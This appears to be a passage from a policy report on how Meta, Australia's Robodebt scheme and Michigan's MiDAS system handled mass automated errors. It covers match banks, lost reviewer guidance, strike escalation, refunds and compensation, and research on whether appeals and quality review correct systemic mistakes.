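Outsiders can't check these details because Meta gave the guidance to the Board confidentially. Meta now considers the second recommendation complete, though only partly implemented. The Board had asked for a year of data on how quickly Meta removes mistaken entries. Meta's update mentions the guidance but no such data. Meta reports its own progress on this and many other recommendations. It had responded to 326 by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

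The Board has since asked for a similar system for symbols of dangerous organisations, where one mistaken decision about a symbol can affect many different images. Meta replied that it would keep using its existing system to flag banks that may be producing false positives. At the end of 2025, Meta was still in the early stages of assessing the request.

### Error rates for match banks

Meta does not publish error rates for its match banks. It argued that such figures could be confusing, because matching is only one part of a larger process and a later step may correct an earlier error. That is true, but in the cartoon case the later steps corrected individual posts and left the cartoon in the bank. Since 2025 Meta has published precision figures for its enforcement overall, but these don't show how accurate the match banks are.

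A useful report would give two error rates, one for entries and one for removals. Suppose a bank has 10,000 entries and 99% are correct. The 9,900 correct entries remove ten posts each, or 99,000 in total. The 100 wrong entries are popular images and remove 1,000 posts each, or 100,000 in total. The wrong entries make up 1% of the bank but cause just over half of the removals. The Oversight Board had this problem in mind when it asked Meta to publish the volume of content affected as well as the error rate for entries.

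Meta's policy on this seems unlikely to change soon. It told the Board that it would have no further updates on the third recommendation. In its public list, Meta uses the label "no further updates" for recommendations that it will not implement or believes its existing work already covers.

### The lost guidance about Öcalan

A mistake in written instructions can affect as many posts as a mistake in a match bank, but engineers can't fix it by deleting a single entry. Turkey has imprisoned Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), on the island of Imrali since 1999. Meta lists both Öcalan and the PKK as dangerous and removes posts that support them. In 2017, partly because of international concern about Öcalan's imprisonment, Meta wrote guidance that allowed people to discuss the conditions of a listed person's confinement.

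The Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation* confirms that reviewers then lost track of this guidance for about three years. Meta failed to transfer it to a new review system in 2018 and had not shared it with its whole policy team. The guidance was still in an annex to the training material, where reviewers were unlikely to find it during their normal work.

In January 2021, an Instagram user in the United States posted a picture of Öcalan and encouraged people to discuss ending his solitary confinement. Meta's software flagged the post, and a moderator removed it as support for Öcalan and the PKK. When the user appealed, Meta said it could not review the decision because of the pandemic. A second moderator reviewed it anyway and agreed with the first.

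Meta found the missing guidance only after the Board had selected the case, while preparing to explain its decision. It restored the post on 23 April 2021. The Board thought that even without the guidance, the post should have stayed up because it did not mention the PKK or endorse violence.

The alarms that Meta uses for match banks would not have helped much here. Reviewers who lack the same guidance tend to reject the same appeals, so too few appeals succeed to set off an alarm. Users couldn't point out the mistake either, because Meta had never published the exception. If they had known that a rule allowed discussion of prison conditions, they could have quoted it in their appeals, and a reviewer who saw several such appeals might have noticed that the rule was missing from the guidance.

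Meta restored the post, but by 29 June, more than two months later, it had still not put the guidance back in the reviewers' instructions. On 6 August it promised that the guidance would be fully in place within two weeks, according to Meta's *Case regarding the support of Abdullah Ӧcalan, founder of the PKK*. So for nearly four months after Meta admitted the error, reviewers could have removed another post for the same reason.

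Meta also told the Board that it was "not technically feasible" to determine how many posts it had removed while the guidance was missing. An exact count of the mistaken removals may well have been impossible, because nobody had recorded which removals the guidance would have prevented. But Meta could have started correcting them without one. If it still had the removed posts, it could have searched those about listed people for words such as "prison" and "isolation" in the main languages, and asked reviewers to check a random sample of the results. If 50 of 500 sampled posts turned out to be allowed, about 10% of the search results had probably been removed by mistake, and Meta would have had good reason to review the rest.

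A search like this would miss some posts, such as images without text. It would still help many more people than restoring one post did.

Meta agreed to check whether it had lost any other guidance during the same period, and expected to finish by the end of 2021. The Board had asked it to publish the results, including how long each policy had been missing, but Meta did not commit to this in its reply.

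### How mistaken decisions can train a classifier

The Board also worried that the missing guidance had affected Meta's classifiers. According to Meta, a reviewer answers a series of guiding questions about a post, and the answers determine whether it stays up. Meta then uses the same answers to train the classifiers to predict whether new posts break the rules.

If reviewers repeatedly make the same mistake, the classifier can learn to make it too. It may then remove similar posts before any person sees them, or send them to reviewers who still have the wrong instructions. Correcting the instructions changes reviewers' later decisions, but their earlier ones may remain in the training data.

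The Board therefore recommended that Meta check its automated enforcement and, where necessary, exclude the mistaken decisions from the training data. Meta declined, saying that the missing guidance was part of the additional material that helps reviewers interpret posts, not part of the guiding questions. In Meta's view, no training data came directly from the guidance, so its absence had not affected the classifiers.

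This argument is not very convincing, because Meta says that the additional guidance makes reviewers' decisions more accurate. If a reviewer without it concludes that a post supports a terrorist, that conclusion presumably affects their answers to the guiding questions, and those answers become training data. Meta could still be right if the questions were so narrow that the guidance would not have changed any answers. It could have tested this by giving the same posts to reviewers with and without the guidance and comparing their answers.

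Meta's reply also doesn't explain what happens to the training data when a user wins an appeal. The new decision might replace the old answers, which would correct the example, or Meta might keep both. The appeal might also have no effect on training, which would leave the classifier learning from a decision that Meta has already reversed.

Even the best of these options would fix only a small part of the problem. Suppose reviewers wrongly removed 1,000 posts about prison conditions, and 30 users appealed and won. If Meta corrected the training data for those 30 posts, the other 970 would still train the classifier to flag such posts. To fix the classifier, Meta would need to find the mistakes nobody appealed and correct their labels too.

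Meta could then use the corrected classifier to find wrongful removals it hasn't yet corrected. It would run the new version on posts the old version had removed, and send any that the new version would leave up to human reviewers. This would miss some errors, and some of the disagreements would be new mistakes. But it would give Meta a list of cases to review, which retraining alone doesn't provide.

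The Oversight Board continues to receive cases about different posts removed for similar reasons. In 2026 it issued one summary decision about five posts that used slurs in a positive context and another about four posts that showed graphic content to raise awareness. Restoring those nine posts corrects only those nine decisions, and a search for identical images would probably miss the next post that reclaims a slur or shows an injury to warn others.

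### The duty to consider identical content

After an Oversight Board decision, Meta has to look for "identical content with parallel context". The Board's charter applies this duty to content that remains on the platform, and requires Meta only to analyse whether extending the decision is "technically and operationally feasible". Meta says it will go somewhat further and apply the decision to such content when possible.

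Suppose the Board rules that a photograph of a protest is allowed. Software can quickly find other copies, but their captions may differ. One person may post the photograph to report on police violence, and another to threaten an officer. The requirement of parallel context should prevent Meta from restoring the threat along with the report, but someone may need to read the captions, which slows the work.

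The charter's wording suits orders to remove a post better than orders to restore one. Read literally, it covers only copies that remain on the platform, and some may well remain when the Board orders a removal. But when the Board orders Meta to restore a post, the other people who need help are those whose copies Meta has already removed, and a literal reading excludes them. Meta's own wording has no such limit, and in the cartoon case the company restored the removed copies.

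Meta's duty under the charter is to look at copies of the post in the Board's case, so it would have done very little for people affected by the missing Öcalan guidance. Different posts about the same prison, or about another listed prisoner, shared the cause of the mistake but were not identical to that post.

The word "operationally" also lets Meta cite the cost of bulk reversal as a reason not to do it. Still, many outside rulings do less for other people affected by the same mistake. Australian officials, for example, lost individual tribunal cases over automated welfare debts but didn't apply the reasoning to other people's debts. The EU's dispute bodies can't require a platform to look for copies of the disputed content either.

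Finally, the duty concerns content, so it doesn't expressly cover the strikes and restrictions that other users received for posting the same thing. Meta lifted these for everyone in the cartoon case, but the charter didn't clearly require it to.

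## Undoing the penalties, debts and losses that followed

Meta uses strikes to decide how severely to punish the next violation, so a wrong strike left on the record can make a later penalty harsher. A removed post may add a strike to the user's account and another to the Facebook page or group where it appeared, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*. Strikes expire after a year. For most violations on Facebook, Meta's *Restricting accounts* gives the following scale.

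| Strikes | Usual penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary limits on some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | 1 day without creating content |
| 8 | 3 days |
| 9 | 7 days |
| 10 or more | 30 days |

Meta closes the accounts of users who keep breaking its rules after repeated restrictions. It may also close an account after a single post if the violation is severe enough, and Meta's *Disabling accounts* gives child sexual exploitation as an example.

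### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose a user has six deserved strikes when Meta wrongly removes one of her posts. The seventh strike stops her from posting for a day. She then breaks the rules twice more. These violations count as her eighth and ninth strikes, so Meta blocks her from posting for three days and then seven. Without the mistake, it would have blocked her for one day and then three. The wrong strike therefore added seven days to her restrictions, six of which Meta imposed for posts it was right to remove.

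When Meta restores a post, it promises to remove the strike and the restriction "so that it won't count against you in the future". This corrects the user's strike count, but she may already have served longer penalties for other posts because of the extra strike. If that strike took her over the threshold for losing her account, Meta would also need to reconsider the closure. Meta's description of how penalties increase with strikes doesn't mention recalculating later penalties when a strike is removed.

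After Meta removed the Urdu newspaper's post about the Taliban, one restriction stopped the page's administrator from creating public posts for three days, and a longer one blocked live video and advertising. The Oversight Board reported that Meta lifted the longer restriction when it restored the post. The three-day restriction had presumably expired weeks earlier.

Users who receive a first strike from Meta can complete its educational exercise instead of appealing. The exercise clears their record, but the post presumably stays down.

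A user who loses one account can also lose others. A BBC story republished by the radio station RTC 89FM describes a man from Aberdeen whose Instagram account Meta suspended in June 2025 over alleged child exploitation. He appealed the same day, but Meta then permanently closed that account and his Facebook and Messenger accounts.

Acting against linked accounts makes sense, because an abusive user can otherwise switch to another one. In the June 2026 case about threats to a journalist, two of the linked accounts that Meta closed had also targeted her, according to the Oversight Board. But if the first ban is wrong, the bans on the linked accounts are probably wrong too.

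They can even affect someone else. 6abc's *Family regains Facebook, Instagram accounts after mistaken suspension* describes a parent who had linked a child's account to supervise it. Meta suspended both people's accounts, so the parent lost the control the link was supposed to provide. After the station emailed Meta, the company restored the accounts one at a time.

### What a platform can restore

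Meta can reverse some of these consequences by changing entries in its own systems. Others happen outside those systems or cause harm before an appeal can be decided.

| What the user lost | What Meta can restore | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| A post | The post | The people who would have read it while it was topical |
| Use of some features | Access, if the restriction is still running | The days already served |
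| An account | The account and its followers | Sales and contact with other people in the meantime |
| Photos and messages | Anything Meta has kept | Anything it has permanently deleted |

Lost reach is especially hard to restore. Meta could show a restored post to people who missed it, but this would be little use for old news or an advert for a sale that has ended. Meta's promise to users covers the post, the strike and the restriction, but not lost income.

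Stored data should be much easier to protect. WABI's *Facebook account disabled?* (2026) reports that Cindy Soler lost access to an account she had used for 17 years, along with all the memories it held. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* describes a similar loss, after which Meta's AI closed the woman's case without letting her appeal. Some users who commented on the June 2026 case said they couldn't download their content after Meta closed their accounts.

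If Meta deletes the data before the user has a fair chance to appeal, admitting the mistake later won't bring the photos back. Keeping the data until all appeals are over would use some storage and leave personal information on Meta's servers for longer. Letting people download their own photos during that time seems a reasonable compromise, at least where the photos aren't the alleged violation.

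### Wrongful bans on Facebook and Instagram since 2025

By the summer of 2025, tens of thousands of people were complaining that Meta had wrongly banned their accounts, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. More than 500 contacted the BBC. Meta had accused many of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. It didn't tell the people whose cases the BBC described which post had supposedly broken the rules.

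In June 2025, a Meta spokesman confirmed a technical error with some Facebook groups (ARY News, *Facebook groups report mass bans after Meta technical error*, 2025). Meta had suspended thousands of groups about harmless subjects such as parenting and saving money. But the company denied that Facebook or Instagram had a wider problem.

When a San Francisco television station asked about several users whom Meta had accused of child exploitation, Meta admitted it had removed their accounts in error but wouldn't say how or why. Woodrow (2025) reported in *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored* that Meta also said it had not seen evidence of a significant increase in mistakes.

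Meta and the users could both be right. If Meta removed many more accounts at the same error rate, it could truthfully report no increase in that rate while wrongly accusing far more people. In July 2025, Meta announced that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children. If 1% of those removals were wrong, Meta had falsely accused about 6,000 account holders. At 5%, it had falsely accused about 32,000. Meta publishes no audited error rate for account closures, so outsiders can't tell whether wrongful removals rose in this way.

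Many of the users in these reports got their accounts back only after a journalist contacted Meta. A 21-year-old woman in Texas had been banned for just over two weeks when the BBC raised her case with Meta's press office. She got her account back about seven hours later, without an explanation. Yassmine Boussihmed, who runs a dress shop in Eindhoven, lost an account with over 5,000 followers in April and lost customers as a result. Meta reinstated the account the same week the BBC asked about her.

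Journalists tend to pick the clearest cases, and may leave out those in which Meta stood by its decision. The San Francisco station came closer to a fair test by sending Meta a list of about 70 accounts at once. Some owners had their accounts back within two days. But although the station contacted Meta four more times, Meta never said how many of the 70 it restored, so we can't calculate an error rate even from this list.

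The wording of Meta's rules may also discourage people from appealing. AARP, an American organisation for older people, quotes Meta's statement that it "can't restore accounts that were disabled for severe violations". Yet Meta restored several accounts that it had closed for alleged child exploitation. The statement presumably covers only cases where Meta still believes there was a violation, but a wrongly banned user could easily think it means an appeal is pointless.

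Restored accounts didn't always stay open. Meta suspended Boussihmed's personal Instagram account five minutes after reinstating her accounts, though the shop's account remained active. In May 2025, Meta banned a former teacher from London, whom the BBC called Ryan, for alleged child exploitation. The BBC understood that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Meta apologised and restored the account. Hours after the BBC asked about his experience, Meta banned him again, this time on Facebook as well. His Facebook account came back two days later, but he was still locked out of Instagram when the BBC published its report.

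Meta hasn't explained these repeated bans. It may have reopened the accounts without removing what triggered the first ban, such as a wrong entry in a match bank or a link to another closed account, so the software banned them again.

Meta has since tried to improve account recovery, and in March 2026 it was rolling out a support hub for people locked out of their accounts. Boston 25 News' *'More than devastating'* reports that after an earlier round of changes, more users came forward to say they had been falsely accused of exploitation. By July 2026, over 60,000 people had signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let humans review appeals.

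Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, was one of the users in the *New York Times* investigation that Constantin summarises. Hackers had seized her accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, lost her appeal within a week and was told she could not request another review.

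Meta's spokesman replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, and that its newer AI tools make fewer mistakes. The newer tools could help future users, but his reply doesn't explain why the appeals failed, and people whom the older tools wrongly banned still need their accounts back.

*Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Meta restored the accounts of several LGBTQ+ venues, publications and community figures. A month later, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described further bans without clear reasons, often of queer and progressive accounts, which led critics to accuse Meta of censorship. Deliberate bias could explain this pattern, but so could a badly trained classifier or an organised campaign of user reports. Meta could help settle the question by giving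 reasons for each ban and publishing error rates for different kinds of account.

In October, Meta's security software mistakenly suspended the No Kings protest movement's Instagram account. The News International's *Meta denies suspending 'No Kings' Instagram account* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that a tool linked to Anthropic's Claude AI had read posts and hashtags about four times as fast as a person would. Meta apologised, but the suspension had coincided with nationwide protests, and restoring the account afterwards couldn't make up for its loss that weekend.

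### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

In Australia, a government scheme called Robodebt wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. The Department of Human Services developed it in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry, reported in July 2023.

The scheme relied heavily on income averaging. Welfare payments depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the department took people's income from tax records that covered longer periods, spread it evenly over those periods, and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that this method, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

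To see how the error arises, suppose a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives the full benefit for the other 13 fortnights, so she owes nothing.

Her income for the year is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If the department assumes that she earned this much while unemployed, the calculation becomes:

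benefit due per fortnight = 550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$125

supposed debt = 13 × (550 − 125) = A$5,525

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. For others, it can also miss a real debt. Someone who claims all year and earns A$300 every second fortnight without reporting it should lose A$75 of benefit in each of those fortnights. But their average is A$150, the most anyone can earn without a reduction, so averaging shows no debt.

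People with irregular work were therefore at particular risk, and many couldn't easily prove what they had earned. A casual worker told a Senate committee that the welfare agency had instructed them to guess their fortnightly earnings, according to evidence quoted by barnoldlaw (2022), a legal blog. The agency later raised a large debt against them, and sending payslips made no difference. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some people couldn't respond to the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress.

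### Three years of tribunal rulings

From 2016, people who challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. The Canberra Times reported that the Royal Commission found 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging. The tribunal accepted averaging in the circumstances in another 114 cases, so it rejected the method in 79% of the 545.

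The people who went to the tribunal may not have been typical, but the tribunal objected to how the department had calculated the debts. A ruling that averaging didn't prove one person's debt gave the department a reason to re-examine every other debt based on averaging alone, but it kept raising such debts.

Australia's Robodebt scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by the country's financial regulator, APRA. In a court case brought by Deanna Amato, the government then consented to orders stating that averaged income alone was not enough to establish a debt. In a later class action, it accepted that such debts had no proper legal basis.

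By then it had raised A$1.7 billion in debts. It had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), or nearly A$2,000 each on average.

### Refunds and compensation for Robodebt

The government began refunds in July 2020 and cancelled unpaid debts. A separate settlement, which the Federal Court approved in 2021, provided A$112 million including legal costs. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* says that about 400,000 people received compensation payments in late 2022. More than half got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50.

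These payments came on top of the refunds, but they hardly covered what people lost by going without the money. At 5% interest, someone who lost A$1,970 for four years would have missed out on about A$425, and someone who had to borrow at a higher rate to pay rent would have lost more. A payment of A$300 therefore left little or nothing to compensate for distress.

The Royal Commission uncovered information that the 2021 settlement had not taken into account. Lawyers successfully appealed that settlement, and on 23 June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further one of A$548.5 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of this, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each, more than ten times what most people received from the first settlement.

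Even compensation can cause new losses. If the welfare agency counted a payment as income, it might reduce the person's benefits, and the tax office might take a share. Parliament therefore had to change the rules. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes the planned exemption from tax and income tests, and OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that the bill was introduced on 10 September 2026 and passed within eight days. Some of the money remained in dispute. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reports that the company that had funded the class action went to an appeals court in late August over its own payout.

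SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The refunds and the two settlements come to only about A$1.4 billion, so the larger figure probably includes cancelled debts that the government had never collected. BTW Media rightly warns against treating all these sums as one award of damages. Cancelling a false debt stops the harm from getting worse, but doesn't give the person any money.

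### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to automatically decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. The software also searched six years of old claims, so some accusations concerned benefits from as far back as 2007 (InsuranceNewsNet, *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*). The agency added large penalties and seized wages and tax refunds to collect the money.

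It later reviewed 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. SBAM, Michigan's small business association, published the results.

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

Unlike appeal figures, these percentages don't depend on who complained, because the agency reviewed whole groups of cases. A reversal means that the agency had no adequate basis for calling the person a fraud. The person may still have owed money, since someone can receive too much by an honest mistake.

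The error rate was much lower when an investigator was involved, but 44% of those findings were still wrong, so investigators weren't a sufficient safeguard. Part of the difference may come from the kind of cases the agency referred to investigators, so it doesn't prove that human review halved the number of mistakes.

Other figures for MiDAS differ because they describe different groups of cases. An earlier review found that 93% of the fully automated findings it covered were wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives 85% as the share of wrong findings in the whole review, but that figure applies only to cases that software decided alone.

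### How long Michigan took to repay people

In August 2017, two to four years after the findings, the agency announced that it was refunding $20.8 million. This averages about $470 per reversed case, although the agency had not collected money in all of them. The refunds were small compared with the agency's penalty and interest fund, which had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM. Some of that increase came from penalties that the agency had been right to charge.

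Compensation for the other losses took much longer. Claimants had sued the state in 2015 over the seizures. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek money from the state, and that October the Michigan Attorney General (2022) announced a $20 million settlement. People had until 14 April 2023 to submit a claim form, according to the State of Michigan (2023). A judge gave final approval only in January 2024, Bridge Michigan (2024) reported, more than ten years after the first automated findings.

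The class had only about 3,000 members. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr (2024) explains that they would receive more than the agency had wrongly taken from them. The settlement averages about $6,700 per person before legal fees, far more than the average refund in 2017.

Many others got no share of the settlement. Michigan Public (2022) reported that it excluded people from whom the state had first taken money before a certain date. Two people could have faced the same false accusation and lost the same amount, but only the one whose money the state first took after the cut-off would be compensated.

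### Who had to act, and what money did not repair

In all three cases, the organisation already had most of the information it needed to reverse the direct penalties. Meta knew which accounts it had closed, and the two governments knew whose money they had taken. But the people affected usually had to do a lot before anyone used those records.

| Remedy | Who had to act | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
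| Meta account | The user, often with a journalist's help | Days to months |
| Robodebt refund | The government, after it had conceded in court | Up to 5 years |
| Robodebt payment under the 2026 settlement | Lawyers and registered claimants | 7 years or more |
| MiDAS refund | The agency, after political pressure and a lawsuit | 2 to 4 years |
| MiDAS compensation | Lawyers, and people who returned a claim form | 8 to 10 years |

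The great advantage of the broad Robodebt and MiDAS refunds was that they reached people who had never appealed, including those who didn't know enough to do so. Requiring a claim form shifts the work back to the people who suffered the mistake. Some will have moved house, and others may be too ill to reply or may distrust another letter from the agency that accused them. This probably explains part of the gap between the roughly 400,000 people paid under the first Robodebt settlement and the 125,000 who registered for the second, though the two may also have had different eligibility rules.

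Claims are still useful for losses that an organisation can't see in its records. An agency can look up the tax refund it took, but it doesn't know whether the person then missed a rent payment or sold a car. Meta can tell that a shop's account was closed for four months, but it would need the owner's financial records to estimate the lost sales. It makes sense for an organisation to return what it took without waiting for a claim, and to ask for evidence only of further losses.

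Other harms cannot be undone. Some people went without food because of Robodebt, and some died by suicide. The Royal Commission found that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals" (quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). People whom Meta falsely accused of child exploitation described a similar fear, and some worried that the police would come. Restoring their accounts doesn't tell them whether Meta passed the accusation to anyone else. A proper correction would tell them and withdraw the accusation wherever Meta had sent it.

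## Why organisations stop after correcting the single case

Organisations often correct only the cases that somebody has disputed, even when their records would let them find others with the same error. Five explanations are plausible. The appeals process may be designed to close cases rather than find the cause of errors. The people who decide appeals may have no control over the rule or the software. The organisation may bear little of the harm, its performance measures may reward speed and volume, and its lawyers may fear that a general admission will invite claims. All five could apply to the same organisation, but some have much better evidence than others.

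### What an appeal can achieve

The standard economic argument for appeals comes from *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995). A court can't easily tell which of its decisions are wrong, but the people who lost often have a good idea. If mainly those with a strong case appeal, the higher court has to review only a small share of decisions, which can cost less than making every first decision more carefully.

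Suppose getting a post back is worth $10 to its owner. The chance of winning an appeal is 60% if the removal was wrong and 10% if it was right, so appealing is worth $6 to a wronged user and $1 to a user whose post was rightly removed. If appealing takes $3 worth of time and trouble, only wronged users will appeal. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”*, shows that a fee can produce the same result when users would otherwise appeal correct decisions, and a subsidy can when wronged users would otherwise not appeal.

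In Shavell's model, an appeal that works perfectly corrects one decision. Shavell treats lawmaking as a separate benefit of appeals. Courts get that benefit partly because judges write down their reasons and other judges follow them, but a Meta reviewer who restores a post doesn't set a precedent.

Appeals can also prevent mistakes. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models an adjudicator who wants to avoid being overruled and can predict when someone will appeal. If the correct award is $1,000 and an appeal costs $200, an adjudicator who would prefer to award $500 will award $800, just enough to make an appeal pointless. Nobody needs to appeal, so the threat costs nothing. Random checks can have the same effect, but somebody has to do them.

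Automated enforcement loses most of this benefit. A classifier can't anticipate an appeal, and it will keep making the same mistake until an engineer changes the classifier. Appeals can improve its later decisions only if the engineer learns of the reversals and acts on them.

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that the comparison with courts is the problem. On her account, platforms run a system of mass administration, and giving users ever more rights to individual review produces "accountability theatre". The important choices come earlier, when a company designs its tools and decides which kind of error to prefer. Individual mistakes may reveal a fault in the system, but correcting them one by one won't fix that fault.

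In an interview with Hendrix for *The Sunday Show* (2022), Douek added that the people who appeal are an arbitrary group. The Oversight Board had received 20 times as many appeals from people who wanted their own posts restored as from those who wanted someone else's removed. She saw no reason to think that Facebook was 20 times worse at one kind of decision than at the other. Similarly, appeals in Shavell's model work less well when only one side can bring them, because nobody then challenges the mistakes that favour that side.

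Replying to Douek in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) objects that individual decisions are part of the system, and that presenting the two as alternatives could undo protections users fought hard to get. She also doubts that the audits and compliance reports Douek proposes would avoid the charge of theatre. But she agrees that individual decisions are "imperfect mechanisms for signaling representative change back to the system".

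The cases in this report support parts of both arguments. Individual appeals can be very useful for finding causes. The successful appeals about the Colombian cartoon clearly indicated a bad entry in Meta's match bank, but nobody had a deadline for acting on that evidence. Companies therefore choose to have appeal systems that only close cases, and they can change them, as Meta has partly done for its match banks.

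### Separate teams for appeals, rules and software

A reviewer who grants an appeal usually can't retrain a classifier or rewrite a rule. Meta's progress report for the second half of 2025 contains several examples of fixes that would need other teams.

The Oversight Board had asked Meta to let reviewers see every image in a post, even when the software sends them only one. Meta was still at an early stage of assessing this and considering how much material it would involve. Until reviewers can see every image, even a careful reviewer can misjudge a post because an important one is missing.

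In a 2021 case, the Board asked Meta to prioritise appeals that rely on an exception to a rule for human review. At the end of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether this was feasible. When Meta changes its lists of slurs, one team collects suggestions from outside organisations, and regional experts and policy staff then review them. This is a sensible way to handle contested words, but a reviewer who notices a harmless word on the list presumably can't delete it without going through this process.

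Low priority could explain these delays just as well as divided responsibility could. When the Board asked Meta to assess how accurately it enforced its rule against exposing people at risk because of their identity, Meta replied that data support for the work "remains limited" and that it was deciding how to find the resources alongside other company priorities. That sounds more like a budget problem than one of divided responsibility.

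There is some evidence that clear responsibility helps. The teams behind some of Meta's match banks quickly spotted heavily appealed items, while the alert about the cartoon probably stalled between two teams. But the banks may have differed in other ways, so this isn't a strong test.

### Who pays for a wrongful penalty

Suppose 5% of a company's account closures are wrong, each wrong closure costs the account's owner $100, and checking a closure costs the company $2. The average check prevents $5 of harm to owners, so it is worth doing. But if the company loses only $10 from each wrong closure, the average check saves it 50 cents, so a company that considers only its own costs won't check.

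If this explanation is right, organisations should take more care where their mistakes harm them more. Meta's cross-check programme, which gives selected accounts extra review, fits that prediction because it protects some of them as a business priority. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to separate these from the accounts it protects for human rights reasons, but at the end of 2025 Meta had not decided whether to do so.

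Meta also gives extra review to some accounts that it has often penalised by mistake. The Board asked it to use what it learns from these accounts to improve enforcement for everyone, and Meta agreed. But its plans for 2026 focus on identifying other accounts that are likely to be wrongly penalised during politically sensitive events. This should help those accounts, but whatever caused the errors will still affect people outside the programme.

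Meta also prioritises reviews mainly by the danger of the post rather than by what the user has lost. The Board suggested studying whether an appeal should move up the queue if the decision had led to restrictions on the user's account. Meta replied that it ranks content for review mainly by severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation. It added that its decisions rarely have outsized consequences, such as account restrictions, that its systems don't detect. That claim is hard to reconcile with the number of people who got their accounts back only after a journalist called.

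The EU's dispute bodies make platforms pay for some of their mistakes, but the sums are probably small. In the second half of 2025, according to Maynard, these bodies decided 7,770 disputes about the largest services, and the platforms lost 6,641. At an assumed fee of €200 per case, the lost disputes would have cost the companies about €1.3 million in total. Platforms owe the fee whether or not they carry out the ruling, so it gives them a reason to avoid disputes but hardly any reason to correct the decision afterwards.

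Cost can't be the whole explanation, because public bodies that don't seek a profit also leave errors in place.

### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals (BVA) decides veterans' appeals over government benefits. For nearly 15 years, it randomly selected 5% to 10% of its judges' draft decisions for quality review by full-time staff attorneys. If they found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before the BVA issued it. The programme was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that a higher court reversed.

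The attorneys read a random selection of drafts, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other respect. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, compared them using data on nearly 600,000 cases and found that the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often they won.

The sample was large enough to make this convincing. If the attorneys reviewed 5% of 600,000 cases, the study compared 30,000 reviewed decisions with 570,000 others. The difference between the two groups in the share of all decisions reversed would then have a margin of error of at most about 0.6 percentage points. If review had prevented even one reversal per 100 decisions, the effect would probably have been visible in the data.

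Ho and colleagues used internal records to investigate why the programme failed, and concluded that meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. For example, suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain a mistake that would lead a court to reverse the decision. If the attorneys record only six, the BVA can report 94% accuracy, but the other 14 go out uncorrected. If they record all 20, veterans get better decisions, but reported accuracy falls to 80%.

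The BVA reported 94% accuracy for 2018, as SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* notes. That year it decided 85,288 cases, 62% more than the year before. David Ames, who co-authored the study and used to run the quality review office, called the accuracy figure "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems", according to Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans claims system* (2019).

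The experiment is much stronger evidence that the review failed than of why it failed. The BVA randomised which drafts the attorneys read, but not how it measured accuracy, so the explanation depends on documents, interviews and a former insider's knowledge. The attorneys may also have missed errors for other reasons, such as having too little time. Still, the explanation fits what the same researchers found at three federal agencies. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* describes years of attempts to balance quantity against quality, and confusion about what quality assurance was supposed to achieve.

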